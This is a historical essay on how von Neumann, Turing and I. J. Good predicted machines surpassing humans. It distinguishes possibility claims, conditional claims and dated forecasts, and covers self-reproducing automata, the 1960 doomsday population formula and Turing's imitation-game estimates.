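# Early predictions that machines would surpass human intelligence, and their influence on later expectations of AI

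## What was predicted, by whom, and how to tell the claims apart

Between 1948 and 1965 the mathematicians John von Neumann, Alan Turing and I. J. Good made statements about machines that might one day match, surpass or control people, and about technology that seemed to be nearing a break in human history. Only some of these statements describe what Good called an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, but later writers often combine them all into one forecast of it. Turing's best-known prediction is about a guessing game played by typed messages, and von Neumann did not mention thinking machines in a remark that is often quoted beside it.

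The worry that machines will surpass humans is older than the computer. A timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) begins in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy them. After the Second World War, the people expressing such ideas included some who designed and programmed computers for a living.

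Von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, worked on set theory, quantum theory and game theory before he turned to computing. He left a theory of automata, or abstract machines, unfinished when he died. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recounts this in an obituary, Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*. Turing (1912–1954), who was British, described a universal computing machine on paper in the 1930s and helped break the German Enigma codes during the war. He then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory before moving to Manchester University. Good (1916–2009) was a statistician who had worked under Turing on the wartime codes.

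### Computers around 1950

All three were describing machines that did not exist. In June 1951 Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the Cambridge computer EDSAC, told BBC listeners that the electronic digital computers in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand, according to the transcript cited in Jones (2004), *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*.

EDSAC had been running since May 1949. According to the University of Cambridge, it had 3,000 valves (vacuum tubes), stood in a room five metres by four and drew 12 kilowatts. It carried out about 650 instructions per second. Another University of Cambridge account says a multiplication took 4.5 milliseconds and a division about a fifth of a second. The memory at first held 512 words of 17 binary digits, or about one kilobyte, and early on the machine typically ran for only minutes between failures. But the alternative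 was people using mechanical desk calculators, and The National Museum of Computing cites an estimate that EDSAC raised productivity 1,500-fold.

The Manchester machine had far more storage. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, calculated a total of 174,380 binary digits (roughly 22 kilobytes). It had 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 digits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 each and about 300 digits elsewhere. Only the tubes, which together held little more than one kilobyte, gave rapid access.

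Scientists used both EDSAC and the Manchester Mark 1 for calculation. Wilkes's list for EDSAC included the orbits of minor planets, the equilibrium of gaseous stars, the passage of radio waves through the ionosphere and X-ray crystallography. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* lists work on optics and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Visitors to the 1951 Festival of Britain could play a Ferranti computer at Nim, a simple game of removing counters, but Wilkes said nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge.

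British newspapers had been calling these machines "electronic brains" since 1946, a phrase that several of the scientists who explained them on the radio disliked. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Jones (2016) found that no speaker in the BBC's talks of the period seriously described the existing machines as brain-like, though they disagreed about whether machines of that type ever could be. The mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners in May 1951 that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Ten days later, in the same series, Turing gave the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He agreed that this sort of description fit the way people then used computers, but denied that it limited how people could use them. The following January, Turing and Braithwaite discussed the question with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson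 in the broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence.

By the early 1960s there was a little more evidence. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have found. He still thought the programs had produced little original thought.

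### Three kinds of claim

A *possibility claim* states that something can be built, without saying that it will be or when. Von Neumann made one in 1948. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he held that above a certain level of complication, automata can reproduce themselves or even "construct higher entities". The passage of time can't refute such a claim. An opponent has to show that the thing is impossible, while a supporter can prove the claim by building it.

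A *conditional claim* says what would follow if a certain machine existed. Good wrote in 1959 that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Someone who thinks no such machine will ever exist can accept this without contradiction. To dispute it, one has to argue that the explosion might not follow even if the machine existed.

A *dated forecast* says that something will happen by a given time, with or without a probability. Turing made the most famous one in 1950, when he said he believed that in about fifty years computers would play his guessing game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People can check such a forecast fairly easily once the date arrives, provided they agree on what counts as passing.

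The kinds of claim are easy to confuse because one author may use two of them in the same paper. Near the beginning of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made a conditional claim about what such a machine would do. In the conclusions, he forecast that somebody would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against the forecast, though not decisively, since Good had only put the odds above even. It doesn't affect the conditional claim. Turing's 1951 radio talk contains a claim that is harder to classify because it combines the two kinds. He said that if machines ever do come to out-think people, it will almost certainly happen within the next thousand years. The time limit applies only if machines do out-think people, so the sentence gives no odds on whether they will.

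### The statements in order

Two of the dates are uncertain. Turing wrote the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme named after the year it was first broadcast, but the catalogue of the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates the typescripts only to "c. 1951". Ulam published von Neumann's remark about a break in history in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam described it as the gist of "one conversation" in a friendship of some 25 years, and the conversation itself has no known date.

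Turing's lecture is about seven years older than the printed record of von Neumann's remark, but nobody can tell from Ulam's text whether the conversation came before or after the lecture. Writers who start with von Neumann's "singularity" and then turn to Turing are therefore guessing at the order. Von Neumann does come first on a different subject, machines that build more complicated machines, which he discussed in 1948 and 1949.

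| Date | What the author said | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Von Neumann: above a minimum level of complication, automata can reproduce themselves or build something higher. | Possibility claim | lukeprog |
| 1949 | Von Neumann: above a critical size, the building of automata by automata can become "explosive", each making others more complex than itself. | Possibility claim | lukeprog |
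| 1950 | Turing: in about fifty years an average questioner will often fail to tell a computer from a person in five minutes of typed questions. | Dated forecast | Turing |
| May 1951 | Turing: by the end of the century it will probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. | Dated forecast | *Can Digital Computers Think?* |
| About 1951 | Turing: once machine thinking has started, machines will soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage. | Conditional claim | lukeprog |
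| Printed 1958, conversation undated | Von Neumann, as Ulam recalled: ever faster technology seems to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as they are. | An impression of a trend, with no date | Ulam |
| 1959 | Good: a good enough machine can design a better one, and an "explosion" follows, towards Utopia or extermination. | Conditional claim | lukeprog |
| 1962 | Good: machines that design machines would bring an explosive development in science; his guess for the year is 1978. | Conditional claim and dated forecast | Good |
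| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and will more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. | Conditional claim and dated forecast | Good |

The 1958 entry fits none of the three kinds well. It has no date, no condition, and nothing specific that someone could build. It is closest to a forecast without a date, but even that label may be too strong, because the entry describes only what technological change "gives the appearance of" approaching.

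Good's last two entries are also closer together than their dates suggest. He finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964. So within about a year of publishing a guess of 1978, he had extended his estimate to the end of the century.

### Five meanings of "surpassing humans"

The claims also differ in what the machine is supposed to achieve. The three men had at least five different achievements in mind, and most of these can happen without the others.

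The most modest claim is *passing for human*. In what Turing called the imitation game, and others call the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. Success is a form of human parity, meaning that the machine does as well as a person on a stated test, though it need not be better than anyone at anything.

*Winning at one task* is a different claim, and machines had already done it by 1950, since EDSAC beat any human calculator at arithmetic. Excelling at a task can even make a machine less likely to pass as human. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by doing sums slowly and inaccurately. By the same reasoning, a machine that did sums at full speed would reveal that it was a machine. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Good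 wrote that it would be "a hollow victory" if a computer beat a chess grandmaster with a trap stored in its memory.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", roughly what people now call superintelligence. Such a machine must exceed people at every intellectual task, so a program that outdid every mathematician alive but wrote mediocre novels would not qualify.

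*Taking control* concerns power, whereas the earlier senses concern ability. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He therefore allowed for a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual respect and still obeys them. People might also hand over their decisions to machines that outperform them at only a few things.

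The last claim is that *technology will change too fast for human affairs to continue as they are*. This was the subject of the conversation that Ulam reported. He used the phrase "essential singularity", which comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. Weapons, medicine or communications could cause such a break without thinking machines.

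The sentence "Turing predicted that machines would surpass us by the year 2000" is ambiguous because "surpass" can mean several things. A reader who knows the 1950 paper will take it to mean that a program fools some judges in a short typed conversation, which is a loose but recognisable summary. A reader who knows Good's work will take it to mean that machines are better than people at everything, and one who has seen a line or two of Turing's lecture of about 1951 will take it to mean that machines are in charge of the world. Turing gave the end-of-century date only for the imitation game. When he spoke on the radio about machines more intelligent than people, he said that if they came, it would be within a thousand years. A critic who attaches the year 2000 to either of the larger claims could declare in 2001 that Turing was wrong, though he never set that date for them.

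That leaves two questions, which need different evidence. The first is what each of these texts claims and whether its argument holds up. The texts themselves provide most of the evidence for this. The second is what influence they had, including who read them, in what form, and whether they changed what anybody expected of machines. A sound argument may have gone unread for decades while a garbled version of it had more influence.

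## Von Neumann on accelerating technology and machines that build better machines

Von Neumann discussed the speed of technological change and its effect on human affairs separately from the question of whether an automaton can build something more complicated than itself. Later readers often credit him with a single idea about runaway machines. He wrote or lectured on both subjects, but the most quoted line, which contains the word "singularity," is in Ulam's words.

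### The sentence in Ulam's obituary

The famous sentence comes on the fifth page of the obituary, among recollections of von Neumann's character. Ulam has been describing his friend's love of gossip, his caution in judging colleagues and his belief that mathematical powers decline after about age 26. He then recalls that von Neumann, who knew that mathematicians judge their work partly on aesthetic grounds, feared that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam quotes him: "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease." Almost immediately afterwards, Ulam writes that one conversation centred on the ever faster progress of technology and on changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He then moves on to von Neumann's sense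 of humour.

Ulam quotes the worry about science and attributes it to von Neumann. He paraphrases the talk of a singularity, and doesn't say which of them held the view or whether they agreed. He doesn't mention machines or intelligence there, and he gives no date. Three pages later, he discusses von Neumann's theory of automata without referring back to the conversation. The nearest clue to what the singularity meant is the worry just before it, which is about people losing interest in the things that now occupy them. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence about the singularity in a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence.

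Ulam seems to have settled on the wording quickly. On 30 December 1957 he sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, explaining that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The draft (Ulam, 1957) already had the singularity sentence in its final form. Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word. Because the sentence is Ulam's own summary of a conversation, written nearly eleven months after his friend's death, it is decent evidence that the subject came up but much weaker evidence that von Neumann used the word "singularity". Ulam does say, however, that von Neumann liked to comment on history in mathematical language, often ironically.

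Ulam also recorded how well von Neumann's forecasts had turned out. Von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail, and Ulam thought it shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were, in Ulam's words, "amazingly correct". But after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of historical events, possibly because of his work on game theory. This is one friend's recollection, not a systematic count, but the mistaken forecast concerned the same broad question as the singularity remark, whether the existing order could last.

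### What von Neumann wrote in 1955

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* is a firmer guide to his views on technology. It dates from 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In it, he argued that the world was entering a crisis because technology had outgrown the planet.

Von Neumann argued that human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. When the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, businesses, armies and governments therefore used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in about the same time. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth there was always more territory to expand into, which relieved the tensions that new technology created. By the 1950s the areas involved were approaching the size of the Earth, so the expansion had to stop.

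Von Neumann saw the effect first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and only Russia was big enough. Nuclear weapons took the process further. He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann expected several technologies to keep accelerating until at least 1980. One was nuclear reactors, which he thought might make energy as free as air within a few decades. Another was climate control. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and suggested people could melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over them. He expected this kind of intervention within a few decades, and feared countries would use it as a weapon.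 Energy is still not free and nobody controls the climate this way, so he was a poor judge of which technologies were about to advance quickly.

Von Neumann's essay discusses computers under automation. He reported that machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, and possibly more than 100,000 magnetic cores, were running for long periods with only a few errors a day or week. He was sure that people would use them to control industrial processes and help plan economies, and he called the total progress in control and communication "explosive". But he treated the machines as tools and didn't suggest that they would think, design their successors or compete with people. They mattered to his argument because, like reactors and climate control, they extended the effects of human decisions across the globe.

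Turning to remedies, he first rejected bans on dangerous technologies. He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that only stopping all technical progress would work in the long run. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, as officials had found when they tried to keep military science secret and succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, by an authority so strong that it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. Finally, he thought a ban ran against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

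Von Neumann wrote that abolishing war would be better, but he doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to bring it about. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political institutions that nobody could yet specify. He asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. His most hopeful point was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an ability to survive them.

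The essay and the conversation that Ulam described both concern accelerating technology and an approaching limit to the way people live. In the 1955 essay, however, von Neumann identified the limit as the size of the Earth, and he refused to say when or how the crisis would end. If he was the one who spoke of a singularity, he probably had in mind this sort of claim about weapons, energy and borders.

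### Poles, essential singularities and growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, "essential singularity" has a precise meaning, different from the one most people now associate with the word "singularity". Functions can stop behaving normally in more than one way. The function 1/z, where z may be a complex number, has a *pole* at zero because its size grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction in the plane.

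The function e^(1/z) has an *essential singularity* at zero, and its behavior nearby depends on the direction from which z approaches. It is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. If z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the value repeatedly circles the origin at a distance of 1. In any region around zero, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number.

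A quantity heads for infinity near a pole, but near an essential singularity it has no single tendency, and you can't predict its behavior along one path from its behavior along another. Read strictly, Ulam's phrase describes a failure of prediction and doesn't imply infinite speed, which fits the rest of his sentence rather well. But he was writing in haste for a memorial, and may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense.

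Accelerating growth needn't lead to a singularity of either kind. In exponential growth, the amount added each year is a fixed proportion of what is already there:

dN/dt = aN

Von Neumann gave an example in a short article called *Defense in Atomic War*, estimating that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to a thousandfold increase in ten years. Growth like this is very fast, but the quantity remains finite on every date. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and a hundred doublings multiply it by about 1.3 × 10^30.

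For a quantity to become infinite on a particular date, its percentage growth rate has to rise as the quantity itself rises. The simplest case is growth proportional to the square of the quantity:

dN/dt = aN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls at the constant rate a. It therefore reaches zero at a definite time, and at that time N becomes infinite. If N starts at N₀, the solution is N = N₀/(1 − aN₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(aN₀).

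Suppose that N starts at 1 and a is 0.01. Both kinds of growth then begin at 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential growth | Growth with the square | Yearly rate of growth with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 | 8% |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

With the square law, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century and the curve goes to infinity at year 100 (a pole). In the first 25 years, though, the two columns differ by less than 4 per cent, so someone living through that period with rough data could hardly tell which kind of growth was under way.

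### The population formula of 1960

Two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, applied the same mathematics to the world's population. They published their paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers rise and then level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against the hazards of nature, so growth per person might increase as the population grows. This would turn exponential growth into something close to the square law.

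They fitted a curve of that shape to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. In simplified form, the result was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. Its typical error over the two millennia was about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is so near 1, the curve almost exactly matches the square-law column in the table above, and the population's doubling time is always about half the time left.

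An uncertainty of eleven years is too large to identify a particular Friday. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek. Among the paper's many jokes, von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that their readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but would be "squeezed to death". They also ran the formula backwards to find when the population was one, and got a date for Adam about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. Their serious purpose was to get people to bring the birth rate down to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family.

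The paper defended the curve by applying it to earlier dates. With the population figures available in their time, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. According to the paper, a forecast made in 1960 extended the curve only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That is true in years since the time of Christ, but in population the extension runs from about three billion people to infinity, and no earlier data show how humans would multiply at such numbers.

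Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, pointed out that in 1994, the formula's halfway point, the real population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. But the formula was already failing, which Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces to the slowing of population growth in the 1960s. Matching the formula in 1994 required growth of 3 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about half that. The total was close only because the population had grown faster than predicted in earlier decades, so a forecaster who checked the total in 1994 would have wrongly gained confidence in the formula.

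After that, the formula's figures and the actual population quickly diverged. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026. On 13 November 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and the other constants are left unchanged, the formula gives more than 30 billion people now.

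No population could have followed the curve to its end. A year and a half before the end date, the formula has the number of people doubling in nine months, about the length of a pregnancy. When a fitted curve reaches infinity on some date, the sound conclusion is that the pattern behind it will stop before then. The curve doesn't show when it will stop, or whether the cause will be catastrophe, crowding or, as happened here, people having fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues stated a condition under their title: the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Two weeks later, Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left the condition out of its headline. In 2026, Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* still presented the date as a deadline for humanity.

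### How a machine can build a more complicated machine

Von Neumann's lectures on automata contain no growth curves or dates. He presented the main idea at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. In the published paper, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he warned readers to take it only as a general outline. He gave a fuller version in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death.

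In his fifth Illinois lecture, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann set out a puzzle about whether machines can make things as complicated as themselves. It seems obvious that they can make only simpler things. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. To build automaton B, automaton A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to carry it out, so A should be the more complicated of the two. But the idea that complexity must decrease seems just as obviously false, because living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced organisms far more complicated than their ancestors.

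He answered that both observations are correct, at different levels. Below a certain critical size, an automaton can build only simpler ones. Above that size, it can build others at least as complicated as itself. He said that the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", meaning that each machine makes others more complex and with greater potential than itself. This language resembles that of nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out in a small lump of uranium and grows in a large one. He had no good estimate of the critical size, but thought it would be in the millions of parts. The largest computers he described in 1955 had well under 200,000 components.

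To show that machines don't have to build only machines simpler than themselves, von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that reproduces itself. It floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. Some process signals, while others are rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join parts or cut them apart. A chain of girders can describe any machine, with a side piece standing for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

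The machine has three working units. The *constructor* reads a description and builds whatever it describes, using up the description as it goes. The *copier* turns one description into two. The *controller* switches the other two on and off in the right order. With a description attached, the whole machine works as follows:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes two copies of the description.
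2. The controller starts the constructor, which uses up one copy and builds the machine described.
3. The controller ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

If the attached description covers the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the new machine is identical to the old one and carries the same description, so it can build another copy.

Von Neumann's machine contains a full description of itself, but that description does not have to include itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions. The reasoning is also not circular because, as he pointed out, he had defined the three units to work on any description before choosing the one that describes them.

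None of the units can reproduce on its own, because the constructor builds a machine but does not give it a description, and the copier only copies descriptions. In 1948 von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copying to the duplication of genetic material, but noted that a real gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete plan.

The design also allows for change. If the description also covers a fourth unit, which can be any machine, the offspring will have that unit even if the parent lacked it. A random error in the part of the description that covers the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. An error in the part that covers the fourth unit will give the offspring a modified version of that unit, which it will pass on. Von Neumann counted this as an inheritable mutation. He wanted the definition of reproduction to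 include the ability to undergo such mutations, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

### Why greater complexity is not yet greater intelligence

Von Neumann proved less about improvement than the word "explosive" suggests. His constructor can build something larger and more complicated than itself, but he explained in the Hixon lecture that this is unsurprising because the extra complexity is already in the instructions, which have to be longer still. The constructor needs something else to supply those instructions. In the 1949 lecture, the only source of new instructions inside the system is random error, and von Neumann did not work out how useful errors would accumulate.

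Von Neumann admitted that he had no proper definition of "complicated". The crudest measure is the number of parts, but by that standard, adding parts that do nothing makes a machine more complicated. He preferred to measure "the potentiality to do things", or how difficult and involved an object's purposeful operations are. This is much closer to ability, and it is the best reason for seeing a link between his theory and later ideas about machine intelligence. But it still covers a great deal besides thinking, including the extremely involved operations of an oak tree.

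A claim that machines can build ever better machines depends on what *better* means, and von Neumann left that open. In the fourth Illinois lecture he said that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying the surroundings it has to deal with. He met the same difficulty in a manuscript that he worked on in 1952 and 1953 and never finished. One of its five main questions was whether automata that build automata could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He promised positive answers on construction and self-reproduction, but wrote that this question first needed a clearer formulation, particularly of what "efficiency" meant.

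According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems. But he didn't expect them soon. He told his Illinois audience that engineers might be close to the limit of what they could build without fundamental new insights into a theory of information, though he added that such statements can sound "awfully ridiculous" five years later.

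Von Neumann used a different argument when he discussed machines doing what brains do. Earlier in the Hixon lecture, he described a theorem by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who had proved that a finite network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann took this to refute the claim that some functions of the brain are beyond any mechanism in principle. In practice, however, the network might be impossibly large, and people might be unable to supply the description. One can say what makes a shape a triangle, even one with curved or broken sides, but nobody could write down everything that makes one thing look like another. The shortest description of the ability to see such resemblances might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. Von Neumann thus argued, with serious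 reservations, that thinking machines were possible, and separately that machines could build more complex machines, but he didn't combine the two into a claim about machines that think better and better.

In the timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lukeprog labels both automata passages a "precursor idea to intelligence explosion", and judges that in 1949 von Neumann "came very close" to stating it. The 1949 passage contains a threshold, a chain of machines and the word "explosive", but it lacks a machine that understands its own design and sets out to improve it, which drives the explosion that Good described ten years later. It also gives no timescale, and life on Earth, which fits von Neumann's description, took billions of years to evolve.

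McCulloch came a little closer. In the discussion at the Hixon Symposium, he had asked about computers that could replace their own parts after an air raid, and von Neumann saw no difficulty in principle. In 1952 McCulloch retold von Neumann's argument about the critical level of complexity, with its machine that gathers parts, assembles a copy of itself and copies its own program. He added a point of his own, that since such a machine can learn, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment". Here the improvement comes from what the parent has learned, whereas in von Neumann's scheme it would have to come from a lucky error or an outside designer. But McCulloch was writing about fitness for an environment, which needn't involve greater intelligence, and he didn't suggest that each generation would be better than the last at making the next one.

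## Turing's forecasts of machines that pass for human

Between 1950 and 1952, Turing made several forecasts of when a machine would pass for human in typed conversation. He argued that a computer could imitate a brain, and he was inclined to think that somebody would find the right program. He agreed that the wisest ground for criticising his view was the difficulty of describing everything a brain does, a task von Neumann suspected in 1948 that people might never complete.

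### From calculating machines to brains

Turing put his argument most simply in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk of May 1951. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A digital computer can imitate any rival calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. The programmer makes the computer work out what the other machine would print, and then print the same thing.
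2. A brain is a machine of this sort.
3. A digital computer with a suitable program will therefore behave like a brain.

Turing called the property in the first premise *universality*, and he had proved a mathematical version of it in 1936. He admitted that a computer can't replace a bulldozer or a steam engine, but he was comparing it only with brains. He introduced the second premise with an "if", as an assumption. Anyone who thinks that what the brain does depends partly on an immaterial soul will reject it.

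In reaching his conclusion, Turing also made the stronger claim that if a machine deserves to be called a brain, a computer that imitates it "will also be a brain". His forecasts depend only on the weaker claim about behaviour.

Turing listed several conditions for the argument to work, and they have held up unevenly.

The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it impossible, even in theory, to calculate what a brain will do. Turing mentioned this in the talk without answering it, but his 1950 paper had dealt with a similar objection, that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in steps. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer can't predict the exact answer the analyser will give for the value of pi. But it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14,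 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less, and a questioner would then struggle to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine can pass for human by giving answers that some person might give, so it could succeed in the imitation game even if Eddington was right. Today's language models also produce text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words and choosing among them.

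Turing thought the computers of 1951 might well be fast enough already because, as he had argued in his 1950 paper, their parts worked about a thousand times faster than the corresponding nerve cells. However, a brain's billions of cells work simultaneously, while the computers of the time did one thing after another. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and needs roughly two arithmetical operations per parameter to produce one word or part of a word. At EDSAC's speed of 650 instructions a second, that would take about 40 years. Somebody may yet find a program that needs far less computation, but on present evidence speed is the condition that Turing misjudged most badly.

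Turing compared writing the program to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and not knowing what to put on it. In his 1950 paper, he had estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", based on his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits if they worked every day of the year.

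Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try a series of child machines and keep the better designs. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because someone who understands a weakness can often think of a remedy. Rewards and punishments would help, but they carry too little information to do all the teaching, so the machine would also need to take instruction in some language. Turing had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine.

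Turing's idea that a machine could be taught like a child is the part of his thinking that has lasted best. Developers train language models on examples instead of writing out the replies or the rules for producing them, and they often can't explain how a model arrives at a particular answer. The training is not much like a childhood, though, since the models learn from far more text than any person could read.

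### How much memory Turing thought it would take

The remaining condition was that the computer have enough storage. Published estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of it, while most of the rest held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, "at any rate against a blind man".

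| What | Binary digits | Modern units |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, as described in the 1950 paper | 174,380 | 22 kilobytes |
| What Turing considered quite practicable in 1950 | 10^7 | 1.25 megabytes |
| A hundred times the Manchester computer | 1.7 × 10^7 | 2.2 megabytes |
| Turing's figure for the imitation game | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition, by Turing's estimate | 2 × 10^9 | 250 megabytes |
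| Range of estimates for the brain | 10^10 to 10^15 | 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 digits per parameter | 6.5 × 10^12 | 810 gigabytes |

In the BBC talk, Turing said that imitating something as complicated as a human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. The figure in his paper was nearly 60 times larger. Part of the gap may come from the new computer Manchester had installed in February 1951. According to the historian Jones, Freddie Williams, who helped invent its memory, spoke in the same BBC series of needing to store about half a million digits. A hundred times that is about 6 megabytes, still far less than the paper's figure. The two estimates are consistent only because Turing said "at least", so the radio figure is best taken as a rough minimum.

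The larger figure, 125 megabytes, was a good forecast of the memory in ordinary computers. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out that personal computers with 128 megabytes of memory became common around 2000. Turing was less accurate about how much memory the game requires. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6,500 times the space he allowed. A program that only chatted might need much less, since Llama can also translate, write software and answer questions on thousands of subjects, but nobody has shown that 125 megabytes is enough.

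### Why the dates differ

Turing's 1950 paper introduces the imitation game with three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Some scholars conclude that the machine has to pretend to be a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* finds that evidence from the rest of the paper and Turing's other writings strongly favours the usual reading, in which the machine pretends to be a person of either sex.

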